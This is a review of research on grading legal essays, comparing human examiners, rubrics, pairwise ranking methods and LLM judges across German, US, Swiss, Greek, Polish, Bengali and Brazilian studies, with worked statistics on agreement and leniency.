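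Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, examined 79 contracts essays from 16 law schools. Essays that discussed major issues and argued both sides while pressing for one conclusion tended to get high grades, as they should. Legal jargon also went with high grades, and poor handwriting and language errors with low ones. Typing removes the handwriting problem, but a language model can easily produce long, polished answers full of legal terms. If examiners reward these features for their own sake, a model may get a better mark than a student whose analysis is equally good.

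Marks also differ between groups of candidates. Glöckner and Towfigh (2016) discuss such differences in the German state examinations in *Messgenauigkeit und Fairness in Staatsprüfungen*, and Nagl cites research that found differences by gender and by the origin of a candidate's name. These differences alone do not show that examiners are biased, because the candidates wrote different scripts. A direct test would have examiners mark the same script under different names.

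Seeing the first examiner's mark influences the second examiner's. Nagl cites research in which second examiners agreed more with the first when they could see the first mark. German constitutional law does not forbid showing it to them. If a second examiner sees a 5 and then gives a 6, nobody can tell whether they would have given a 6 or a 9 without seeing the 5. A study that uses such marks will overestimate how well examiners agree.

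US bar examiners put more effort into consistency. Nagl describes safeguards that high-stakes examinations use in addition to having graders practice on the same scripts. Supervisors slip in scripts with known scores to catch graders who have become stricter or more lenient. Two graders mark each answer independently, and someone else resolves large differences. The new US bar examination uses this approach for its written answers.

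Calibration, or practice on common scripts, makes graders settle on one interpretation before they start. In the Thai experiment, the researchers deliberately left out this step, so the strict and lenient examiners never had to resolve their disagreement about the missing provision. Calibration would probably have improved their agreement, but it could not have shown which interpretation was right.

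### How comparisons become a ranking

Comparing answers draws on an old idea in psychology, that people can often tell which of two things is better more reliably than they can score either one alone. Comparison also removes differences in leniency, because an examiner who gives everyone three points too few will still prefer the same answers. In Hufeld's data, however, leniency accounted for at most about a third of the disagreement, so to remove most of it, comparison would also have to make examiners agree more about particular answers.

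Suppose ten examiners compare answers P and Q to the question about the letters. P reaches the right result for a bad reason, while Q is well reasoned apart from one wrong rule. Eight examiners prefer Q and two prefer P.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a strength, θ, and chooses the strengths that best fit all the comparisons. The probability that Q beats P is

e^θ(Q) ÷ (e^θ(Q) + e^θ(P)).

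This equals 0.8 when Q's strength exceeds P's by ln 4, or about 1.39. Only the difference matters, so researchers usually make the strengths add up to zero, which gives Q 0.69 and P −0.69.

The model can also rank answers that nobody has compared directly, so a limited number of comparisons can produce a complete ranking. If a third answer, R, beats Q two times out of three, its odds against Q are 2 to 1. Q's odds against P are 4 to 1, so the model puts R's odds against P at 8 to 1, or an 89 percent chance of winning.

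The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the same kind of curve but updates the scores after every comparison. Each competitor typically starts with 1,500 points. A competitor that leads by *d* points has an expected result of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where 1 is a win and 0 is a loss. After the comparison, its score changes by *K* × (actual result − expected result), where the constant *K* controls how much each result changes the score.

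P and Q both start at 1,500, so each has an expected result of 0.5. With *K* = 20, if the first examiner prefers Q, Q rises to 1,510 and P falls to 1,490. If the second examiner then prefers P, P gains slightly more than 10 points because it had the lower rating, and moves just ahead of Q, at about 1,500.6 to 1,499.4. P leads even though each has won once, because Elo scores depend on the order of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all the results together, so it rates P and Q equally.

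### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with rubrics in a large experiment. The 30 tasks came from a benchmark developed by the legal AI company Harvey and were typical work for a large US law firm rather than examination questions. One task was to rewrite a clause to favor the client, and another was to answer the arguments in an opponent's brief.

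The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three quality levels. They prompted it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgment. They generated 50 answers for each task and level, so different attorneys usually saw different examples.

Fifty-one legal professionals, with a median of ten years' experience, evaluated the answers. For each task, an attorney saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with an expert's rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, alternating between the two methods from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

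For each task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into strengths. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the intended order. A perfect order scores 1, swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1.

| | Attorneys, rubric | Attorneys, comparison | GPT-5.4, rubric | GPT-5.4, comparison |
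|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" | 57% | 97% | 37% | 70% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 53% | 83% | 23% | 57% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.74 minutes | 1.92 minutes | – | – |

The attorneys recovered the full order in at least 23 of the 30 tasks when they compared answers. When they used rubrics, they put "excellent" above "intermediate" only slightly more often than expected by chance. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two correlations is 0.49 to 1.02, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

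The correlation of 0.91, however, was measured with about 17 attorneys comparing the answers to each task. When Yang and colleagues divided the attorneys by experience, each group had far fewer judgments per task, and the correlation for comparisons fell to between 0.22 and 0.74. Comparison still did better than the rubric in every group. A benchmark with one or two attorneys per task is unlikely to reach a correlation near 0.91.

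The rubric's low score is more surprising, because it also comes from about 17 attorneys per task, and averaging that many scores should remove most individual errors. The rubrics probably didn't measure the differences the prompts had created. They gave points for specific content and deducted points for faults such as irrelevant material, and all three versions may have contained much of the same content.

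GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern when used as an automatic grader. Its rubric scores placed "excellent" answers below "good" ones in most tasks, while its comparisons ranked them in the intended order somewhat more often than not. Its rankings agreed weakly with the attorneys', with a correlation of 0.20 for rubrics and 0.38 for comparisons. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the attorneys more closely on comparisons, with a correlation of 0.61.

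The experiment's main weakness is its definition of quality. The "correct" order of the answers comes from the instructions given to Claude, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic. The prompts may also have changed the answers' tone or style in ways that attorneys noticed when comparing answers but that the rubrics did not score. If so, comparison would recover the intended order without measuring legal quality any better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

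The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers are usually mixed. One may be thorough but unclear, and another may be elegant but miss a central issue. A rubric can record these strengths and weaknesses separately, but an attorney comparing answers has to combine them into one choice.

The results don't contradict Strecker and colleagues, who measured whether correctors agreed with one another, not whether they ranked answers in the intended order. A marking scheme can improve agreement even if it omits an important quality. The rubrics in *JudgmentBench* didn't ensure close agreement either, since reliability was only 0.44 when several attorneys scored the same answer. No pair of answers went to more than one attorney, so the experiment cannot show whether attorneys agree more when they compare answers than when they score them.

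### Ranking Taiwanese bar essays

In *Semantic Evaluation of Legal Essay Reasoning with Transfer-Learned LLMs*, Yu and Shao (2026) applied Elo scores to civil-law essays. They trained four versions of a small language model on essay questions and model answers from Taiwan's bar and judicial examinations. Eight law students then compared essays by these versions and the original model on ten questions. Each student judged two random pairs per question, making 160 comparisons.

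The two versions trained on the material ten times ranked first and second. The two trained on it 100 times ranked below the original model, which suggests that too much training made the essays worse. The students agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58.

This is weak evidence for an exact ranking. Each version appeared in about 64 comparisons, so its share of wins has a sampling error of about six percentage points. The participants were students, and the models were far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

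Majority opinion is a poor test of whether an alternative view is defensible, although Yu and Shao also argue that it is a suitable test of legal plausibility because lawyers often disagree about open questions. If seven of eight graders hold the usual view, a well-argued essay for the other view may lose most of its comparisons, even though German law forbids graders from marking it wrong. In an earlier part of the project, where graders gave scores from 0 to 10, Yu and Shao had told them to follow the standard answers and avoid minority opinions, which can improve agreement simply by ruling out legitimate disagreement.

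### What a ranking leaves out

Eight of ten examiners preferred Q to P, but both answers could be excellent or both could be failures, so the preference doesn't show whether either candidate passed. The same essay may also rank near the top in a weak year and in the middle in a strong one. To set a pass mark, examiners could include a few scripts of known quality and pass everyone who ranks above the weakest acceptable one.

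That would supply a pass mark but still no reasons. German candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade, and students who want to improve need to know what was missing. Examiners could write a reason under each criterion while comparing answers with scripts of known quality, but Nagl notes that nobody has tested this combination. Nagl thinks simple comparison suits ranking models better than grading students.

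Comparison may not save time either. Each answer in *JudgmentBench* appeared in only two comparisons per attorney. A comparison took about one minute for each of its two answers, while scoring an answer with a rubric took 4.74 minutes. If these times carry over to an examination, comparison is faster only when each script appears in fewer than about five comparisons. With ten comparisons per script, 200 scripts would take 1,000 comparisons and about 32 hours, while scoring each script once with a rubric would take about 16 hours.

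### What examiner disagreement means for a model's score

A model's mark on a single essay depends heavily on who grades it. Hufeld estimates that 28 percent of marks lie more than two points from the average of all correctors. The experts behind recent benchmarks also disagree. According to Nagl, the reliability of a single reviewer in *BenGER* was 0.63, while weighted kappa was 0.49 among the experts in *LEXAM* and alpha was 0.36 among those in the Thai study. These are different measures, so they cannot be used to rank the groups by agreement.

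Using more questions reduces the error in the average mark, but only if different examiners mark them. With marks as scattered as Hufeld's, the average of 100 answers, each marked by a different examiner, would have an error of only about 0.2 points. If one examiner marked all 100, that person's leniency or harshness would affect every mark, and the average could easily be a point too high or too low. This matters less when the same person grades two models, because it affects both. It is a serious problem when researchers grade a model themselves and compare it with students graded by other examiners, as happened with GPT-4's bar essays.

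Disagreement between examiners also limits how well an automatic grader can appear to perform. A perfect grader, one that always gave the average mark of a very large panel, would have a correlation with a single examiner equal to only the square root of that examiner's reliability, because the examiner's own errors would lower it. With a reliability of 0.58, that is 0.76. Against the average of three such examiners, it would reach 0.90. A correlation of 0.75 would therefore be nearly the best possible result in a study that used one such examiner, but well short of it in a study that averaged three.

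## Can a language model grade legal reasoning as well as an examiner?

In some subjects, the best LLM judges agree with an examiner about as closely as a second examiner would, provided they have a reference answer and a rubric for the question. Even then, their mark for a single answer is often at least two points off the examiner's on the German 18-point scale. These errors matter much less when researchers average marks over many answers to compare models.

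Researchers turned to automatic grading because experts are slow. Fan and colleagues report that the experts who checked the grading of *LEXAM*, the Swiss benchmark, each needed about ten hours for 50 answers. The benchmark has 2,541 open-ended test questions and results for about 35 models. At that speed, one person would need about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, to grade every model's answers once.

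### From shared words to rubrics

The oldest automatic grading methods count the words an answer shares with the reference answer. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark built from the Greek bar examination, describes two earlier legal benchmarks that used such methods. One scored answers to Chinese bar questions with ROUGE, a measure designed for summaries. The other scored answers to everyday legal questions in French with METEOR, a similar measure from machine translation. That benchmark's developers did not check whether the scores agreed with experts' marks.

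Suppose the reference answer to the question about the letters is "The buyer accepted before the withdrawal arrived, so there is a contract." The answer "The buyer accepted after the withdrawal arrived, so there is no contract" is wrong about the facts and the result, but it contains 10 of the reference answer's 12 words. "Posting completed the deal on 3 June" is correct but shares only the word "the" with the reference answer.

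Newer measures such as BERTScore use a neural network to compare words by meaning, which helps with synonyms but can still give too little weight to a single "before" or "no". Fan and colleagues rejected all these measures for *LEXAM* because wording can be similar when the legal reasoning is unsound and different when it is sound. They did not test this on their own questions, but the example about the letters shows the problem.

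An LLM judge can follow an argument phrased in unfamiliar words, but how well it grades depends on what it is given besides the student's answer. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) measured this on German student answers. Each of 27 models graded 87 answers three times with each of four prompts. Every prompt included the case and the student's answer. One added only a minimal instruction to grade on the 18-point scale. The other three added detailed grading instructions with a reference answer, a rubric, or both.

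The table shows the quadratic weighted kappa between the examiners' marks and those of five of the models.

| Subject and model | Minimal instruction | With reference answer | With rubric | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public law: GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Public law: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Public law: GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Public law: Mistral Large 3 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
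| Public law: GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Criminal law: GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Criminal law: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Criminal law: GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Criminal law: Mistral Large 3 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Criminal law: GPT-5.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

With only the minimal instruction, 23 of the 27 models had a kappa below 0.1 in criminal law. A judge without a reference answer has to solve the case itself, and it will miss any of the candidate's mistakes that it also makes. For example, a judge that also applied the rule that a posted acceptance counts only on arrival would give answer Q full marks. General criteria such as "quality of the legal argument" would not help, because Q's argument is sound if that rule is right.

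The judge also has to mark as strictly as German examiners, who hardly ever give more than 15 of the 18 points. A judge that ranked the students perfectly but gave most of them 12 to 15 points would still have a low kappa.

A reference answer gives the grading model the correct law and the expected result, but the model must still decide how much each step is worth. Adding a reference answer raised GPT-5's kappa in public law from 0.58 to 0.79. A task-specific rubric specifies how much each step is worth, and on average it helped the models more than the reference answer did, although it contained less legal detail. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than detail.

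Some of the improvement may also come from showing the judge how strictly to mark, because the rubrics came with a table for converting the total into a grade on the 18-point scale. Testing a prompt with the reference answer and the conversion table, but no points for individual steps, would separate the table's effect from that of the points.

GPT-5.1 is the main exception. It had the highest kappa of any model in public law with the minimal instruction, and did worse with every addition. GPT-5.2 also did worse than the older GPT-5 when both had a reference answer and a rubric. One possible cause is that Al Zubaer and colleagues ran the models with default settings, under which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answer without a separate reasoning phase. A newer version of a model can be a worse grader, so researchers who change the model need to check its marks again.

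### How good is a kappa of 0.91?

GPT-5's kappa of 0.91 in public law equals the average agreement between the course leader and the human correctors who used the same rubric. This is the strongest evidence that a model can match human examiners on German case solutions, but it comes from only 16 scripts on one case, the same Munich scripts that Strecker and colleagues used to test their marking scheme.

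If kappa behaves like a correlation here, a kappa of 0.91 on 16 scripts has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.76 to 0.97. The published margin of 0.016 measures only how much GPT-5's results varied over three runs on the same scripts.

Despite this high kappa, GPT-5 gave exactly the course leader's mark in only 29 percent of cases and was two or more points away in 33 percent. Human correctors might do no better. The spread of marks that Strecker and colleagues found suggests that two correctors with the rubric would also differ by two or more points about a third of the time.

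The criminal-law results are much weaker. GPT-5 gave the examiner's exact mark to 12 percent of the 71 answers and was two or more points away on 58 percent. The answers, also from an earlier study, were take-home papers on a single case. Students had several months to write them, and the papers average about 6,600 words, more than four times the length of the public-law scripts. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that long, open-ended answers are harder to grade.

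The rubric and the examiners' marks may also be part of the reason. In public law the course leader wrote the rubric and gave the marks, whereas in criminal law research assistants gave the marks and a legal expert wrote the rubric afterwards. Nobody measured how far those assistants agreed with one another. If they often disagreed, no judge could match their marks closely.

In the earlier study of the criminal-law papers, older models were given neither a reference answer nor a rubric, and the correlation between their marks and the examiners' was about zero. Better models and better prompts both seem to have contributed to the improvement since then. With the minimal instruction, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.31, and adding the reference answer and rubric nearly doubled it.

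### The judge used for *LEXAM*

Fan and colleagues gave their judge a reference answer for each question and a single grading prompt for the whole benchmark, rather than task-specific rubrics. Two authors with doctoral-level legal training drafted the prompt, tested it with GPT-4o on answers from a range of courses, and revised it until they were satisfied with the marks. The main difficulty was deciding how heavily to penalize mistakes.

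The judge explains how the answer compares with the reference answer, writes feedback in the style of a professor, and then gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the reference answer has four sub-points and the candidate gets two of them right, the score should be about 0.5. Some reference answers are only notes that mark an element with a plus sign if the candidate must affirm it, a minus sign if the candidate must deny it, and both signs if either view is acceptable when well argued. The prompt explains these signs.

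The judge should generally penalize anything that is not in the reference answer, unless the judge is certain that it is legally correct and relevant. A defensible alternative therefore escapes this penalty if the professor included it in the reference answer. Otherwise, whether it is penalized depends on the judge's knowledge of Swiss law.

One published example involves a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and a third person, who lives in France. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the question is whether the Swiss Private International Law Act governs the validity of the arbitration clause. The professor's answer is no, because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court looks only at the parties to the proceedings, and both live in Switzerland. A model answered yes, relying on Article 193 of the Act.

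An LLM judge gave this answer 0.2. Its explanation was that the relevant provision was Article 176, and that the answer left out where the parties lived and how the court had interpreted the rule. The low score seems fair, but the explanation is partly wrong. It also describes Article 193 as a rule on foreign awards, when that article is about depositing an award with a Swiss court and foreign awards are covered by Article 194.

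For the final results, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each grade every answer, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. This reduces the effect of a model overrating its own answers, and it counteracts general leniency. When GPT-4o graded alone, its scores were on average 1.19 points out of 10 higher than the experts' scores.

Taking the lowest of the three judges' scores for each answer lowers the average score considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers averaged 82, 74 and 76 points out of 100 with the individual judges, but 67 with the lowest scores. This average is below the other three because each judge is the strictest on some answers.

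Taking the lowest of three judges' scores suits judges that are too generous. If their marks were right on average, the lowest would be too harsh. Al Zubaer and colleagues compared the lowest score with the middle one, using models with freely available weights. When the models had both a reference answer and a rubric, the middle score worked better for three large models and the lowest for three smaller ones.

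### The alternative annotator test

Fan and colleagues checked their judge on the 50 answers that their three experts had scored. The answers came from models of varying quality, including some deliberately weak ones. Between pairs of experts, the scores had an average correlation of 0.70, a weighted kappa of 0.49 and an average gap of 1.95 points out of 10. The pair with the highest correlation, 0.75, also had the largest average gap, 2.14 points. Those two experts largely agreed on which answers were better, but one probably marked more strictly or used a wider range of marks.

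The researchers then used the alternative annotator test to see whether the judge could replace one of the experts. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert, and average the other two experts' marks for each answer.
2. Compare the judge's mark and the left-out expert's mark with that average. Whichever is closer wins the answer.
3. Count the judge's wins over all 50 answers, and use a significance test to check that a lead over the expert is unlikely to be due to chance.
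4. Repeat this for each of the other experts. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of them.

Researchers can give the judge an advantage in step 3 because it is cheaper than an expert, but Fan and colleagues did not for their main result. The judge won 36 answers against the first expert, 34 against the second and 37 against the third. All three results were statistically significant, so it beat every expert.

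To see why a judge can win so often, suppose the experts give an answer 4, 7 and 8 points, and the judge gives it 6.

| Expert left out | That expert's mark | Average of the other two | Expert's distance | Judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The judge wins all three comparisons with a mark that none of the experts gave, because its mark lies between theirs. The win is deserved if the experts' differences are random errors, since the middle is then the best estimate of what the answer is worth. But if the strict expert and the lenient experts hold different, defensible views of the law, the judge still wins with a mark that represents neither view.

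A judge can also gain by avoiding very high and very low marks, even if it learns little from the answers. Fan and colleagues tested this with imaginary graders that gave every answer the same mark. A grader that always gave 3, or always gave 4, won 50.7 percent of its comparisons with the experts without reading any answers, though that is not enough to pass the test.

If the experts' errors are independent and normally distributed, a perfect grader, one that always gave the average mark of a very large panel, would win only about 35 of 50 answers on average, because the average of two experts is itself unreliable. *LEXAM*'s judge won 35.7 on average, about as many as a perfect grader would. A judge whose errors were half as large as an expert's would win about 31. With only 50 answers, chance can easily change a count by three or four, so the test can't reliably distinguish a nearly perfect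 judge from a fairly good one.

The test is therefore good evidence that, on these 50 answers, the judge's marks were closer to the experts' shared view than a single expert's were, but it cannot show that the shared view was right. As with the Thai examiners, measuring distance to an average favors judges that mark like the majority.

There are also reasons to expect somewhat worse results elsewhere. The experts coauthored the paper and had read the judge's prompt before grading, so they and the judge had much the same instructions. Independent examiners might interpret the task differently. The researchers also tried 12 judges and combinations of judges on the same 50 answers, then chose a combination that had done well. Selecting a judge this way tends to overstate how good it is, and testing it on new answers would give a fairer result.

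Combining the models clearly helped on these answers. Alone, GPT-4o beat two of the three experts, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each beat none. In Fan and colleagues' detailed results, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B together beat no expert unless the comparison gave them an advantage, though Fan and colleagues write that this pair also surpasses human judges. If it did, other researchers could grade *LEXAM* with open models alone.

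The judge's results also apply only to answers written by models. When Fan and colleagues tried the judge on answers written by people, its scores matched the experts' less well. Students write under time pressure and learn to be concise, and the researchers had designed the prompt for the longer answers that models produce. The researchers decided not to compare models with students on the open-ended questions.

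### GPT-5 and the grades of US professors

In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) tested language models' grading of real student answers from final examinations in four subjects at up to four leading US law schools. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* lists the subjects as civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. According to Al Zubaer and colleagues, GPT-5 graded 205 answers that professors had already graded. Its marks correlated with the professors' at up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without explicit guidance.

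Both figures are the best results, not averages. A correlation of 0.93 still allows some disagreement about individual students. If the marks follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the students whom the professor placed exactly in the middle of the class would be between the 36th and 64th percentiles in GPT-5's ranking.

The result without guidance is much better than most results in *GradeLegal* with the minimal instruction. But the two studies used different measures, and a correlation does not measure leniency. Leniency matters less at US law schools that grade on a curve, where a student's grade depends on rank in the class, than in Germany, where the pass mark is fixed.

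Professors also wrote the rubrics. Eric Posner, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Chicago Law School's article that an examination answer has a range of reasonable grades rather than one objective grade. A more detailed rubric brings the model closer to one professor's approach, but leaves less room to reward a creative or unexpected answer. With a professor's rubric, GPT-5 could therefore agree with that professor more closely than a colleague without the rubric would. In Klein and Hart's experiment, where the professors had no common rubric, the reliability of a single professor's grade was only 0.58.

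A better comparison is with how closely a professor's grades agree when the professor grades the same scripts twice. The University of Chicago Law School reports that GPT-5's agreement with the professors sometimes approached that level. This suggests that GPT-5 can apply a professor's rubric almost as consistently as the professor can. Daniel Schwarcz, who co-wrote the study, is more cautious. In Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025), he says it is not yet known whether models grade examinations as reliably as people do.

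### Ranking models and marking one answer

A benchmark needs a judge that ranks models correctly, which is easier than marking every answer correctly. To measure this, Chlapanis and colleagues had two Greek lawyers grade five models' answers to each of 87 bar questions, with separate marks from 1 to 10 for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis.

The researchers then compared two kinds of judge with the lawyers. The first had the reference answer and general criteria for the three marks. For the second, lawyers had also highlighted the passages in each reference answer that mattered for each mark, and the most important words within them. For example, in one question a doctor's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabeled bottle. The lawyers could highlight the article that makes an employer liable for an employee's mistakes as something an answer must cite. Highlighting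 takes much less work than writing a rubric with points for every step.

To compare the rankings, the researchers used soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes account of how clear each model's lead is. For two models, A and B, they first calculate a *p*-value from the lawyers' marks. This is the probability that A would lead B by at least the observed amount if the two models were equally good. They calculate another from the judge's marks. The judge's score for the pair is

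1 − |*p*(lawyers) − *p*(judge)|,

and its final score is the average over all pairs of models.

Suppose the lawyers' marks put A clearly ahead, with a *p*-value of 0.02. A judge that also puts A ahead, but less clearly, might have a *p*-value of 0.30 and score 0.72, while one that puts B ahead might have a *p*-value of 0.90 and score 0.12. A judge that cannot distinguish any of the models, with a *p*-value of 0.5 for every pair, would always score at least 0.5, so a useful judge must score well above that.

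| Judge | Reference answer and general criteria | With highlighted passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The highlighted passages helped the stronger judge models but made Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano worse at grading. As in *GradeLegal*, extra guidance helps only models that can apply it.

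The two lawyers scored 0.85 against each other, almost the same as the best judges scored against the lawyers' combined marks. Combined marks are more reliable than one lawyer's marks and so easier to agree with. The similar scores therefore do not quite show that GPT-4.1-mini ranks models as well as a lawyer does.

A judge can do well on this measure even if many of its individual marks are wrong. As with human examiners, random errors largely cancel out over 87 answers, and general leniency largely cancels out when the same judge grades both models. But an error of 2 points can easily decide whether a single candidate reaches the Greek pass mark of 6.

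Adding more questions to a benchmark does not average out a judge's preference for one model's way of writing. In *LEXAM*, with GPT-4o as the only judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four points higher than GPT-5 on a 100-point scale. With either DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-32B as the judge, GPT-5 scored about two points higher. The published sampling errors for these averages are about half a point or less, so the choice of judge matters more here than the choice of questions. LLM judges can reliably separate a strong model from a weak one, but a lead of a few points may disappear with a different judge.

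A student has only one script, so grading errors can't average out. A third of GPT-5's public-law marks were at least two points away from the course leader's, and a script that deserves 5 points fails if the judge gives it 3. Al Zubaer and colleagues recommend LLM grading for practice cases and self-assessment, but not for grades that count unless further tests show it is reliable enough. Schwarcz told the ABA Journal that he still refuses to use AI as the first grader, because students expect a person to grade their examinations and have not agreed to anything else.

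Posner suggests using a model to check grades that a professor has already given. The professor would reread any script where the two marks differ sharply. The model's mark would not need to be right for this to work, as long as large differences often meant the professor had made a mistake.

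## How do automatic graders go wrong, and how is that detected?

An LLM judge can agree well with examiners on average and still pass work that should fail. In a Polish experiment, one such judge gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three texts that the official examiners had failed with scores of 8 to 37.

### Three failed judgments in Poland

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish language model, on the 2025 qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. Candidates are qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. In the written part, they have 120 minutes to read the facts of a dispute and draft the Chamber's judgment, with reasons. The models could search statutes, commentary and earlier decisions, while human candidates had to rely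 on memory.

In the case, a public body had rejected a company's bid because one document was incomplete. The company should win, because Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law required the public body to ask for the missing material first. The judgment also had to settle formal points, such as whether the appeal was filed on time when the deadline fell on a Saturday.

A candidate needs 50 points and no "cardinal" (disqualifying) error to pass. The official committee marked the three judgments, and Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark them. They gave it the committee's criteria, the maximum points for each, and a correct twelve-item legal analysis of the case.

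| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (committee) or wording of the ruling (LLM judge) | 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
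| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

*In each pair, the committee's mark comes first and the LLM judge's second.*

Legal provisions and analysis of the facts account for nearly four-fifths of the total difference. The LLM judge and the committee almost agreed on language for the two larger models.

The committee would have disqualified all three judgments regardless of how many points they scored. The cardinal errors it described included the wrong number of panel members, missing signatures, misplaced reasoning, and irrelevant or nonexistent provisions, such as an "Article 514(4)". Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided. GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that was not in the case and cited unrelated decisions in support. Karp and colleagues do not say which of these errors would have been enough on its own to disqualify a judgment.

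The LLM judge's prompt did not mention disqualifying errors, so the judge had no instruction to fail anyone for them. That does not explain why it gave Bielik 28 out of 30 points for legal provisions. The LLM judge wrote that Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3) when it should have considered Article 107(2), the provision that decides the case. Yet it called this mistake a "minor discrepancy" and took off only two points.

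The twelve-item analysis probably contributed to this, because it listed the correct findings but not how many points each was worth. The judge also could not use it to detect an invented article, since it contained only correct provisions and the judge had no copy of the statute to check. Most of the other comments were about headings, long sentences and lack of detail. Even the committee members initially thought the texts looked legally valid.

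The experiment covers only three texts and one LLM judge, a model from 2024. The committee knew that the texts came from AI, which may have made it harsher, although its members denied this. But harshness is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. The two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.80 because both put Bielik last, so correlation, the usual statistic, would not have revealed the problem.

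### Bengali legal advice

Automatic graders can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a difference that experts can see. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 50 legal questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in a Facebook group. The models answered in Bengali, and three Bangladeshi lawyers and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 5. The table shows the two best models.

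| | Lawyers: GPT-4.1 Mini | Lawyers: Gemini 2.0 Flash | LLM judge: GPT-4.1 Mini | LLM judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.37 | 4.11 | 3.56 | 3.71 |
| Completeness | 4.33 | 3.88 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Conciseness | 3.93 | 4.06 | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Clarity | 4.58 | 4.18 | 4.50 | 4.65 |
| Overall | 4.25 | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.77 |

The lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 Mini, while the LLM judge slightly preferred Gemini. In a test that compared the two models' answers to each question, the lawyers' preference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001) but the judge's was not (*p* = 0.355).

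A second test, which covers all six pairs of models at once, found no significant difference between these two even in the lawyers' scores (*p* = 0.15). The first test suits the experiment better because the second does not account for both models having answered the same questions. The first result would also remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons, since 6 × 0.001 = 0.006.

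The lawyers' preference between the two models was much stronger on clarity than on accuracy, so the disagreement was not mainly about law. The LLM judge may have been worse than the lawyers at telling which Bengali answer was easier to follow. It agreed with them that both models were better than Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1.

### Leniency and length

LLM judges differ in how generously they mark. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 written questions from Brazilian examinations for aspiring judges. Four LLM judges scored every answer from 0 to 10 using the official rubrics. Across all 23 models, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 4.8 points, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus each gave an average of 4.0.

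A lenient judge can change which models pass, but it distorts their ranking only if it is more lenient toward some models than others. For example, a judge might favor its own answers. In *Magis-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro scored its own answers 0.62 points higher than the other three judges did, but it was lenient toward nearly every model. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, none of the four favored itself by more than about 0.2 points.

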